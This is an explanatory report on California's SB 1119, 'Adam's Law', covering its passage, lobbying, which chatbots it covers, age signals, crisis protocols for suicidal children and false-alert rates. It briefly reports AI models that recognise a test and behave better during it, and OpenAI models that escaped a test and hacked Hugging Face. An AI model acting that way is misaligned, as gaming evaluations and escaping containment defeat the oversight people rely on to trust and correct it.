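Two of SB 1119's three authors chaired Assembly committees that the bill had to get through. Bauer-Kahan chaired the privacy committee, and Wicks chaired Appropriations. The bill also had a Republican coauthor, Assemblymember Kate Sanchez.

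The Assembly amended SB 1119 on August 17 and again on Friday, August 28, suspending a rule on deadlines to make the second amendment. California's constitution requires a bill to be available in its final form for 72 hours before the last vote. The session ended on Monday, August 31, so there was almost no time left for further changes.

On August 30, the Senate moved AB 2023 to its inactive file at Padilla's request. The Legislature needed only one of the two bills, and having both had provided a backup in case either stalled. AB 2023 died in the inactive file because the two-year session was about to end.

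The next day, the Assembly passed SB 1119. Senator Steve Padilla's office announced the vote as 64 to 4, while the legislative record gives it as 69 to 4. The counts probably differ because Assembly members may add their votes after a roll call if doing so doesn't change the outcome, and Padilla's office announced the result before some had done so. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 39 to 0, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026). On the same day, it gave final approval to SB 903, the bill on AI therapy for which Maria Raine had also testified in April, and to a Padilla bill on toys that contain companion chatbots.

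### Who supported and opposed the bill

By July, the supporters included Common Sense Media, Children Now, the AI policy group Encode, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Los Angeles Unified School District. Children Now and Encode also asked for a stronger bill, and CFT, a teachers' union, said it would support the bill only with a ban on chatbots programmed to simulate affection or friendship with children. When AB 2023 passed the Assembly, Steyer said in Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026) that companies had designed many companion chatbots "to keep kids hooked" at the expense of their safety.

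The business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet both opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. TechNet's most practical complaint was that the bill, SB 1119, overlapped with SB 243. Both required reminders for minors and a protocol for suicidal users, but the details differed, and companies could not tell whether meeting one law would satisfy the other. TechNet also objected that lawmakers had no evidence yet on whether SB 243 worked. This was true, since SB 243 had applied for only a few months, but waiting for its first reports would have meant waiting until the second half of 2027. The American Innovators Network said yearly risk assessments and audits would cost startups too much for their size.

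The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the bills at first because they did too little. In an April 9 letter, the Children’s Advocacy Institute (2026) made three objections:

- The bills banned a chatbot from claiming to be human or conscious, but a lonely child could become attached to a chatbot that admitted it was a machine and still offered friendship.
- For psychological harm, the bills covered only "severe" cases. The institute asked whether California would let toymakers give children burns that were not severe.
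- The required risk assessments ignored the possibility that an AI system would recognize a test and behave better during it, which researchers have found in models from the major developers.

The first objection fits Adam's case best, because nobody has suggested that he thought ChatGPT was a person. By July, the institute had moved to supporting the bill if its authors adopted parts of a New York bill modeled on AB 1064.

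Both sides won some changes. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, removes the parts of SB 243 that dealt specifically with minors, which addresses much of TechNet's complaint about overlap. It also bars chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. The Children's Advocacy Institute therefore got much of what it wanted on its first point, but not on the other two. The industry groups failed to remove outside audits or the right to sue, although the last amendments narrowed families' grounds for suing.

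Some critics thought the whole effort was a mistake. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Stringer that restricting chatbots could harm children who already relied on them.

### How OpenAI came to support it

OpenAI took no public position on the bill in the spring. Neither the Senate committee's analysis for the April 20 hearing, available from CalMatters, nor the July analysis in the Assembly lists the company as supporting or opposing it.

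OpenAI was heavily involved in private. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's three authors and that the talks were sometimes tense. A company spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved." Forlini also reported that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it doesn't allow users under 18. Under the final text, however, companies that bar children are exempt from most of the duties but must still determine users' ages and publish an account of how they do it.

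OpenAI published its endorsement on August 31, shortly before the final votes. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the company praised the bill for protecting teenagers while preserving their access to AI. Its letter of support to Newsom is dated August 28, the day of the last amendments (OpenAI, 2026).

O'Leary's list of requirements that OpenAI strongly supported included age checks, independent audits, parental tools and limits on targeted advertising, but not the right of families to sue. She praised lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses" of ChatGPT's memory, which in her view helps the company apply safeguards and notice worrying patterns. The version of the bill before the Assembly's privacy committee in July would have required a child's conversations to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. The final law dropped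 that rule but still requires memory between conversations to be off by default.

Both documents also say that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. This is weak evidence that teenagers don't use it as a companion, because the same teenager can do both. Adam also used ChatGPT for homework, so he would have counted among the nine in ten.

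The timing suggests that OpenAI had seen the final amendments before they were public, or at least knew what to expect, and found them acceptable. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that Altman tried to speak with the governor in the last week of August, and that the amendments that Friday narrowed the situations in which families could sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week.

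None of this proves that OpenAI obtained those amendments. Other companies and trade groups wanted a narrower right to sue, and the authors had reason to compromise because they needed a signature from a governor who had vetoed the previous bill. Wicks said they had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards." Drafts and emails from the last two weeks of August would show who proposed which words.

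OpenAI was also changing its approach to state laws. In 2025, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had written favorably about proposals for a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to a political committee opposed to such rules. But by August 24, 2026, the company was asking California to toughen an AI safety law it had once fought, after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On August 18, it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with many of the protections in SB 1119. A company that has already built most of what a bill requires has less to lose if it passes, and may gain if competitors have to catch up.

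### How much the bereaved parents changed

Families who had lost children were part of this debate from the start. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that public outcry over such cases had helped AB 1064 pass the Assembly in 2025. Parents testified at a US Senate hearing that September. In an April 2026 release from her office, Assemblymember Wicks said she had heard "so many devastating stories from parents." In the same release, Bauer-Kahan said that what happened to Adam was "not an edge case; it is a warning." The three authors later said they had worked alongside families.

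Lawmakers have good reason to describe their work this way, so their statements are weak evidence of how they would have voted otherwise. The votes are only slightly better evidence. The Senate passed SB 1119 with no votes against it a month after Maria Raine's testimony, but the Legislature had also passed AB 1064 with bipartisan support in 2025, before she spoke in Sacramento.

In 2025, Adam's parents and dozens of advocacy groups asked Newsom to sign AB 1064, and he vetoed it. In 2026 the parents supported a milder bill, and he signed it. Their story was just as terrible the first time, but by 2026 legislators had dropped the near-ban he objected to, and the company the Raines were suing had come out in favor of the bill. The parents probably did a great deal to put the subject on the agenda and to make a vote against the bill uncomfortable, but they seem to have had less influence over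 how strict the law could be.

The families' influence may be clearer in the law's details. Most of what Maria Raine asked for in April is in the law in some form, but the bill she was supporting already contained it. One requirement that does not appear in the July analysis is more closely connected to families like hers. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Bereaved parents or their lawyers may have asked for this, but the public record doesn't show who did.

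### The contest with Washington, and New York's bill

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, along with other bills on children and the internet. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described the limits on chatbot sessions as part of that package. Padilla hoped the law would become a "national blueprint." That depends partly on whether the federal government lets states regulate AI.

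Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a law that would replace state rules with a national framework.

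Under the order, the proposed framework should not preempt state child safety laws. That exemption seems to cover Adam's Law, but it applied only to the advisers' proposal. The task force could still sue over a child safety law, and Congress could ignore the exemption. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order could undo Adam's Law only through an act of Congress or a court ruling.

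The wording of any exemption would matter a great deal, because Adam's Law protects children partly through risk assessments and audits of general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. A company could argue that these rules govern AI development and not child safety. California could reply that they apply only to the risks a chatbot poses to children.

OpenAI has supported both state and federal regulation. O'Leary wrote that California had an opportunity to set a standard "in the absence of federal action." The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reported that the company supported four of the state's AI bills, including the one on companion chatbots, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules on advanced AI. These positions are compatible if the national rules are at least as strict as California's or leave the state's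 child safety laws in place. If weaker national rules replace those laws, families could lose protections that OpenAI endorsed in August.

In May 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that, like SB 243, requires AI companions to have a protocol for users who discuss suicide and to tell users they are interacting with AI. By July 2026, New York lawmakers had also passed S9051, which builds on the language of AB 1064 and which the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted California to copy. A law on that model would test Newsom's prediction, because companies would have to either make their chatbots safe enough for minors or bar minors from using them.

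## Which chatbots the law covers and how a service learns that a user is a child

Adam's Law protects a child only if the product counts as a companion chatbot and the company must treat the user as under 18. Neither condition was clearly met in the case of Adam Raine, who started using a general-purpose assistant for homework.

### What counts as a companion chatbot

The law takes its definition from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). A companion chatbot is an AI system with "a natural language interface," which people use by writing or speaking ordinary sentences, and it gives "adaptive, human-like responses." Almost any product that runs on a large language model would meet this definition, but a phone menu or a bot that matches keywords to stock answers would not.

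The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs." The Legislature didn't define social needs, but it listed two features, human-like traits and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions. Both follow the word "including," so they read more like examples than requirements, though a company could argue otherwise.

The law defines a companion chatbot by what it is "capable" of doing, regardless of why the company built it or how it advertises it. A student who asks only about geometry is still using a companion chatbot if another student could use the same software for companionship.

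ChatGPT fits this description well. In its July analysis of SB 1119, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini "can also be companion chatbots." The committee noted that many of these models write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter the user. It added that Sam Altman had likened ChatGPT to the AI in the film *Her* and said it could "act like a friend."

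A year earlier, an analysis of SB 243 for the California Legislature had contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with Replika and Character.ai, which their makers market as companions. A company could cite that passage to argue that the law doesn't cover its chatbot, but the passage is about marketing, which the law's definition doesn't mention. OpenAI would also find it awkward to argue that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT, because it endorsed the law, which is named after a ChatGPT user.

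Adam's Law requires memory to be off for children by default, but a parent can turn it back on. The chatbot therefore remains capable of sustaining a relationship with a child, and a company that cited the default to argue otherwise would also have a weak argument.

SB 243 exempts three kinds of product:

- bots that people use only for customer service, a business's operations, "productivity and analysis related to source information," internal research or technical assistance
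- video game bots that can discuss only the game, and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir a user's emotions

Adam's Law adds two more exclusions in its definition of an operator, which GovBuddy reproduces. An operator is a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. The definition excludes colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational settings, and employers and other organizations that offer one only to their own personnel for work.

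### The homework assistant and other disputed cases

Suppose a company sells a homework assistant to high school students. If the assistant explains the assigned reading and declines everything else, it probably can't meet anyone's social needs, so the company doesn't need an exemption. If it will also talk about a breakup, the company would have to rely on the exemption for "productivity and analysis related to source information." That phrase fits explaining a textbook chapter well, but a prosecutor could argue that the other listed uses are mostly for business, and that the word "only" excludes a tutor that students also confide in.

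In Mondaq's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, the law firm Crowell suggested that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes.

The exclusion for educational institutions covers only colleges, so a high school that gives its students a general-purpose assistant may be an operator. Business groups read an earlier version of the bill this way in an April letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), which states that the bill applied equally to public entities.

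Industry has objected to the definition since 2025. Technology groups called it "overbroad" and warned that it could accidentally regulate general-purpose AI, according to PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues*. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that it is unclear whether a customer's repeated chats with one bot amount to a sustained relationship. The California Broadband & Video Association asked lawmakers to use New York's definition instead, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of another chatbot bill.

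The law's definition is vague at the edges, as critics say, and a small company may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether its product is covered. But a definition based on what a company intends or advertises would probably have missed the product Adam used. The Legislature had good reason to accept some vagueness, given what it was trying to prevent.

### Narrower bills in other states

Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, some with an exemption that Adam's Law lacks.

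Transformer's March 2026 article *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho, all of which closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service, which could free companies such as Google and Meta from the rules. A stand-alone ChatGPT app would presumably remain covered. California applies the same test to a chatbot inside a social media app as to one with its own app.

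The bills also differed on when a company must treat someone as a child. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty." Arizona's protected only "an account holder who is a minor," which could exclude a child who chats without registering.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the bill at a Hawaii hearing. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, the Google-backed trade group, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see." This is good evidence that Google liked these bills but weaker evidence that it wrote the exemption. Google did not answer questions about its role.

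MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by midyear. Arizona's governor had vetoed that state's bill, and Hawaii's bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

### How many minors use companion chatbots

The broad definition also makes it hard to count the children the law protects. Roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily, according to a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited. The legislators who wrote the bill instead cited Common Sense Media's figure that 72% had used one at least once.

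The committee gave no sample size, age range or question wording for its figures, so it is hard to tell why the two differ. Respondents may have understood "companion" differently. A teenager who does homework with ChatGPT and sometimes complains to it about his friends might or might not say that he uses a companion chatbot. Under California's definition he is using one either way, so a survey that asks only about products sold as companions would undercount the children the law covers.

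There are fewer figures on why people use companion chatbots. The 2025 analysis for the California Legislature cited MIT Media Lab research in which about 12% of users used them because they were lonely and 14% to discuss mental health or personal issues. Those percentages are for users in general, not minors.

### Checking ages, or treating everyone as a child

Section 21811 of the new law lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

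A company that does not check ages may lift the default limits on memory, notifications and time only for someone it actually knows is an adult. An office worker would have to stop after two hours a day until the company knew she was over 18. These limits might suit a product for young children, but they would be nearly unworkable for ChatGPT, so the large general-purpose services will almost certainly check ages.

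The California Chamber of Commerce complained in April that several duties referred to "users" and so seemed to cover adults. Most of the final provisions refer to a "child user" instead. The children's rules now apply to adults mainly when a company chooses not to check ages or mistakes them for children.

A company can also bar children from its service, as Anthropic does. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits, including one over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. Public prosecutors can sue a company that bars children if it fails to check users' ages or to publish how it checks them.

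The exemption from the other duties applies only to a company that doesn't allow child users "once age has been determined." A ban on children in the terms of service is therefore unlikely to be enough. If a company writes "18 and over" in its terms but serves a user whose phone reports an age of 16, it is allowing a child user in any ordinary sense.

Adam's Law gives families a narrower right to sue than it gives prosecutors. In the text that CalMatters reproduces, families can sue only over certain duties that a company owes to children it allows on its service. If a child gets past a ban because the company never checked ages, the parents might have no claim under Adam's Law. They could still use other laws, including SB 243, whose suicide protocol covers users of every age.

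Most of the child protections begin on July 1, 2027. Section 21811 has no delayed start date, so it appears to apply from January 1, 2027, when California's age signal system also starts.

### How the age signal works

The system comes from AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote in 2025. Governor Newsom signed her amendments to it, AB 1856, on the same day as Adam's Law. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the signal works as follows:

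1. When someone sets up an account on a new phone, tablet or computer, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. An adult user or a child's parent enters it. The Act doesn't require identification.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store. The developer receives the bracket but no name or birth date.
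4. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal."
5. If the developer has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the user's age is different, it must go by that information.

This improves on SB 243, whose extra protections for minors applied only when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The law firm ZwillGen pointed out that SB 243 did not make clear when an operator counts as knowing this. For apps, the signal mostly removes that uncertainty.

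The age signal is only as accurate as the age somebody enters. A 13-year-old who sets up his own laptop can claim to be 30, and a developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable if the signal is wrong. Companies are not allowed to prompt users to change the age they entered.

Older devices are another gap. By July 1, 2027, operating systems must let account holders enter an age on devices set up before 2027, but they don't have to require it, so many parents will probably never enter one.

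The signal also describes only the device's main user, so a child who borrows a parent's tablet appears to be an adult. The Act excludes liability for such errors. Streaming services had raised the problem of family accounts with several users, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026). Under the final text, if an account holder has told the company that a particular subaccount belongs to a child, the company must go by that age.

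### Chatbots on the web

Many people use ChatGPT in a browser rather than an app, and AB 1856 nearly covered that use. The bill's spring versions, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, would have added browser makers to the system, along with operators of websites that other laws already required to verify ages. Those websites might well have included chatbot sites under Adam's Law.

A Senate committee then removed those provisions in the July 1 amendments. In *A.B. 1856*, a letter for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, Alajaji (2026) withdrew the group's opposition because of the change. In its analysis of SB 1119 for a hearing that same day, the Assembly still expected AB 1856 to include websites, so the analysis was out of date almost immediately.

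The final Act covers some use of the web. If a developer has received a signal about a child's age through its app, the law also treats the developer as knowing that age when the child logs in to its website, at least on the same device. The developer receives no signal for a child who has used only the website.

If a company can't determine a user's age through the signal, as with that child, Adam's Law requires it to use a standard from a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. Under that standard, a company can treat a user as an adult only if it has reasonably determined that the user is not a minor.

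The details depend on regulations that the state hasn't finished. The draft in the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would require companies to use methods whose accuracy they can test and measure, publish the results, let people appeal, and apply a finding that someone is a minor on both the app and the website. The permitted methods include "biological or behavioral signals," according to Mondaq's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026). For example, a company might estimate age from a face or from how someone writes.

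The California Department of Justice estimated that age checks would cost companies with the largest user bases an average of $82,707 in the first year, which would be trivial for OpenAI. The 2024 law required the regulations by January 1, 2027. Officials were still reviewing public comments in late November 2026, according to the department's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). After they finish, another state office has 30 working days for its own review. Chatbot companies may therefore have to start using the standard before they know exactly what it requires.

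### A 16-year-old with geometry homework

A 16-year-old boy might install ChatGPT in the fall of 2027 for help with geometry, as Adam began using it three years earlier. If his parents entered his birth date when they set up his new phone, OpenAI will receive his age bracket, 16 to 17, the first time he opens the app. It must then treat him as a child, even while he is asking only about geometry.

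This may be the best feature of the design, because the parents only have to enter their son's real age. They don't have to realize that a child can come to confide in a study tool, and nobody has to identify the message where the conversation moved from homework to something else.

If nobody entered an age on the phone, OpenAI would have to use the fallback. If the boy had set up the phone himself and claimed to be 18, the app would receive an adult signal, and the outcome would depend on what other information the company had about his age. A stored note of a user's real age, like the one the Raines say ChatGPT kept on Adam, looks like the kind of internal information that a developer may not "willfully disregard." OpenAI could answer that people also tell chatbots the ages of characters in stories, and that one remark is not clear and convincing. That answer would be much less persuasive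 if the user had spent months asking questions about high school.

### The privacy objection

Alajaji wrote that nobody should have to "provide or verify their age to access the internet," and that the Digital Age Assurance Act still posed risks to privacy and security. EFF had argued earlier that the Act doesn't explicitly require companies to verify ages, but that the threat of liability would push them toward identity checks and face scans. Adults would then lose some of their anonymity so that companies could recognize children.

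The lawmakers behind Adam's Law called the signal "privacy protective" in a California State Senate release. The Act partly supports that description. A developer learns which of four age brackets a user falls into, may not ask the operating system for more information than it needs, and may not share the signal for unrelated purposes. AB 1856 also forbids anyone to request a signal unless a law requires it. OpenAI learns almost nothing new from the bracket of an adult who already has a ChatGPT account in her own name.

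Bagchi told Transformer that "there's no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive." California's signal avoids most of that problem because it doesn't verify anything, but this also makes it easy for a child to get around.

EFF's argument is stronger against the fallback. A company receives no age bracket for someone who uses a chatbot only on the web, or whose computer runs one of the open-source operating systems that the Act exempts. The company then needs other evidence to conclude that she is an adult, and a face scan or an analysis of her conversations reveals far more about her than a bracket does. When the Senate committee took websites out of AB 1856, it exempted them from the signal, but it may have made these more intrusive checks more common for chatbots.

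## What must happen when a child talks of suicide

Starting July 1, 2027, Adam's Law requires companies to have a crisis response protocol for users they must treat as children. The protocol documents the steps a company follows when a child expresses suicidal thoughts or is at risk of self-harm. More directly than any other part of the law, this requirement addresses Maria Raine's complaint that her son told ChatGPT about his plans and nobody told his parents.

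### What the protocol has to include

The protocol's stated purpose in the signed text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, is to reduce the risk that a chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child. Provisions for helping a child already in danger appear in a list of things every protocol must contain.

Companies must provide "timely" support to a child in crisis, which they can hardly do without some way of detecting the crisis. But no clause orders them to monitor conversations, and the law sets no standard for how accurate the detection must be.

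The support must include a clear referral to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or a crisis text line. Earlier versions of the bill required this once the company determined that a child had expressed suicidal thoughts. The final version dropped that condition without replacing it, so it is unclear when a company must make the referral. SB 243 is clearer, requiring a referral when a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts. In April, however, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection interpreted SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer several chatbots. If that interpretation is right, Adam's Law requires a service with a single chatbot to give referrals to children, but the service may not have to give them to adults.

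The protocol's last stage begins if the company "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The law doesn't define those words. "Credible" presumably rules out jokes, song lyrics and fiction. "Imminent" seems to rule out a child who often thinks about suicide but doesn't intend to act soon. Because the duty depends on what the company determines, not on what it should have noticed, a company whose system missed obvious signs could argue that it never determined there was a threat.

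After making that determination, the company must do at least one of two things:

- If the child's account is linked to a parent's, it can notify the parent as soon as practicable and tell the child that it is doing so.
- It can give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988, the national suicide and crisis line, or an equivalent service.

On the ordinary reading of "at least one," a company may offer the child a button that calls 988 without telling the parent, even if their accounts are linked. Adam's Law therefore never strictly requires a company to warn a parent before a child is hurt. If no parent has linked an account, the crisis line is the only listed option available.

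A direct connection is better than a phone number at the end of a message because the child can reach a trained person with one tap, but the child has to want to talk to that person. According to the lawsuit, Adam received crisis resources many times and kept talking to ChatGPT.

A company must not choose the parental notice if it would "risk a threat of serious harm to the child." If a girl had told the chatbot that her father beats her, or a boy that his parents would throw him out if they learned he was gay, the company would have to offer the crisis line instead. It has to judge the danger mostly from what the child has written, and the law doesn't require it to ask the child before sending the notice. The company also has no duty to look for another adult, such as a grandparent or a school counselor.

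The company must also tell children with linked accounts in advance, in language suited to their age, that it may notify a parent about signs of danger.

### From 24 hours to "as soon as practicable"

Lawmakers rewrote the rule on parental notices several times. The table combines the dates in LegiScan with the successive versions reproduced by CalMatters.

| Version | What would trigger a notice on a linked account | Deadline |
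|---|---|---|
| March 25 | The account shows a substantial risk that the child may suffer a covered harm | 24 hours |
| April 28 and June 25 | The same | 12 hours |
| August 17 | The company knows or should know of conversations related to suicide or self-harm | 12 hours |
| August 28 (final) | The company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and doesn't choose the crisis line instead | As soon as practicable |

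The Senate privacy committee, where Maria Raine testified, cut the time from 24 hours to 12, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the same trigger and 12-hour period in its July analysis.

Until August, the "covered harm" that would have required a notice included suicide, other physical harm, financial harm and severe psychological harm. A parent might have received an alert if the chatbot was helping a child to starve herself. The August 17 version dropped the harms other than suicide, but it covered suicide so broadly that, read literally, it would have required a notice about a student writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

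Lawmakers had good reason to narrow that wording, but eleven days later they made it much narrower than the March version, which would have covered a child who described a plan without saying when he meant to carry it out. They could have kept "substantial risk" and applied it only to suicide and self-harm.

The loss of the 12-hour deadline matters less. In an emergency, a notice that arrives after 12 hours may be useless, and "as soon as practicable" could mean minutes if the company has an automatic system. But a parent or prosecutor could easily prove that a company had missed a 12-hour deadline, whereas companies can argue at length about what was practicable.

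### Notices and records after a child is hurt

Section 21812.5 applies if a company has already notified a parent under the protocol, or if it "knows" that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot. The company must then notify a parent if it hasn't yet and if doing so is practicable. This duty doesn't depend on a linked account, though without one the company may not know how to reach the family.

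It must also preserve any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, in a usable form that it can export, for at least three years. During that time it can't delete the child's account. Parents keep any right they have under California's privacy law to request the child's data.

These records could matter a great deal to a family. The Raines had Adam's conversations because they found them on his phone. If a child had deleted everything, or the parents couldn't unlock the device, the company might hold the only copy. The 48-hour deletion rule in the spring versions of the bill could have made this worse.

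The August 17 version, by contrast, would have required companies to keep every conversation with every child for as long as the chatbot was in use, plus ten years. If a company had reason to know that a child had died or seriously self-harmed, it would have had 12 hours to review the conversations, notify a parent if possible, and report to local authorities and the attorney general. A company would have had reason to know if a child showed a risk of self-harm and then stopped using the account.

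That silence could easily have been innocent, since teenagers lose phones and change apps. Keeping every child's private conversations for a decade or more would have created a serious privacy risk. The final version is more sensible on both points, but it also removed the report to authorities. Without that report, the state may hear of deaths only through lawsuits.

The final wording has three weaknesses:

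- The phrase "based on" is ambiguous. It could mean that the company learned of the self-harm from the conversations, or that the conversations led to the self-harm. On the second reading, a company would have to accept some blame before the duty applied, which few would do.
- A company that notifies a parent about an imminent threat must preserve the records, but one that offers only the crisis line apparently need not, unless it later learns that the child was seriously hurt. The rule slightly favors the option that tells the family less.
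- The section doesn't repeat the exception for dangerous homes. If a company withheld a notice because a father was violent and the girl then seriously harmed herself, it might have to notify a parent after all. It could try to reach the other parent, or argue that a safe notice wasn't practicable.

### Would anyone have told Adam's parents?

The Raines say Adam wrote about suicide in December 2024, which was a warning sign but hardly an imminent threat. By January, according to their complaint, he was asking about methods. Under the final law, a company could have found the danger credible and still concluded that it wasn't imminent.

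The attempts he described in March and April are different. A boy who has just told a chatbot about a suicide attempt may well try again soon, and a careful company would treat that as an imminent threat. His messages might also have triggered section 21812.5, which calls for notice to a parent after serious self-harm. But the section applies only if the company "knows," and OpenAI could argue that it doesn't know something merely because its software received a message that no employee read. The August 17 version would have avoided much of this argument by also covering what a company had "reason to know."

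Adam's parents would also have needed a linked account to be notified before an injury, and they saw no reason to worry about ChatGPT. The law gives families a new reason to link accounts, because a child can't lift the default limits on use without a parent. A boy who wanted more than two hours a day might therefore ask his parents to link their accounts. If he was content with two hours, or had hidden his account, they might never learn that he had one.

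The law only partly meets Maria Raine's complaint. It requires a crisis protocol and gives parents some claim to be told after a serious injury. But a chatbot company will have no duty comparable to a therapist's until the threat is imminent, and even then it need not tell the parents. If the accounts had been linked, the June version of the bill would probably have alerted them weeks or months earlier.

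### How companies look for signs of danger

Companies usually begin with a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones. It scores each message or conversation, and the company sets the threshold score that triggers a response. A lower threshold catches more children in danger but also flags more harmless conversations. A keyword search is worse because it would flag an essay on *Hamlet* and miss a child who writes that nobody will have to worry about him after the weekend.

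In its April analysis of a different chatbot bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted OpenAI's policy on monitoring. OpenAI wrote that it uses classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked content and other automated tools, and that its staff "may review flagged content." The listed responses were penalties for breaking rules, and included warning a user, restricting the account and stopping the user from sharing content. None involved calling a relative or a crisis service.

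A company can detect a danger and still do too little about it. The committee described an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it didn't alert the police, and she opened another account. The Raines say Adam's messages received high self-harm scores, but those scores would have helped him only if they had led someone to act.

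OpenAI introduced parental alerts for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts. As OpenAI described the system at its launch, software looks for possible signs of self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company acknowledged that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and said that was better than staying silent.

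OpenAI's system goes further than Adam's Law. "Acute distress" is probably a lower threshold than an imminent threat, and the system includes human review, which the law doesn't require. Parents who link accounts with OpenAI may therefore get more than the legal minimum. But the system is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it at any time, and another company could meet the law with only a crisis-line button.

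### Why most alerts could be false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate covers all users, not only children, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

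Because few users are at risk of suicide, even a good detector makes many mistakes. Imagine a hypothetical service with one million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk. If its detector catches 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would flag 1,350 users correctly and 9,985 wrongly.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
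| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the alerts are right (1,350 of 11,335), and the detector misses 150 people who are in danger.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the detector wrongly flags 1% of users who are not at risk. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, there would be about 1,000 false alerts, and more than half of all alerts would be right. That rate is hard to achieve when the system checks every message, because someone who sends 100 messages a week gives it 100 chances to make a mistake. If the mistakes were independent, a detector that wrongly flagged only one message in 10,000 would still flag about 1% of such users each week.

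Human review reduces false alerts, but it can also cause more people to be missed. Suppose reviewers dismiss nine in ten of the false alerts in the original example, but also one in ten of the correct ones. About 1,215 correct and 1,000 false alerts would remain, so roughly 55% of the remaining alerts would be correct. The number of people missed would rise from 150 to 285.

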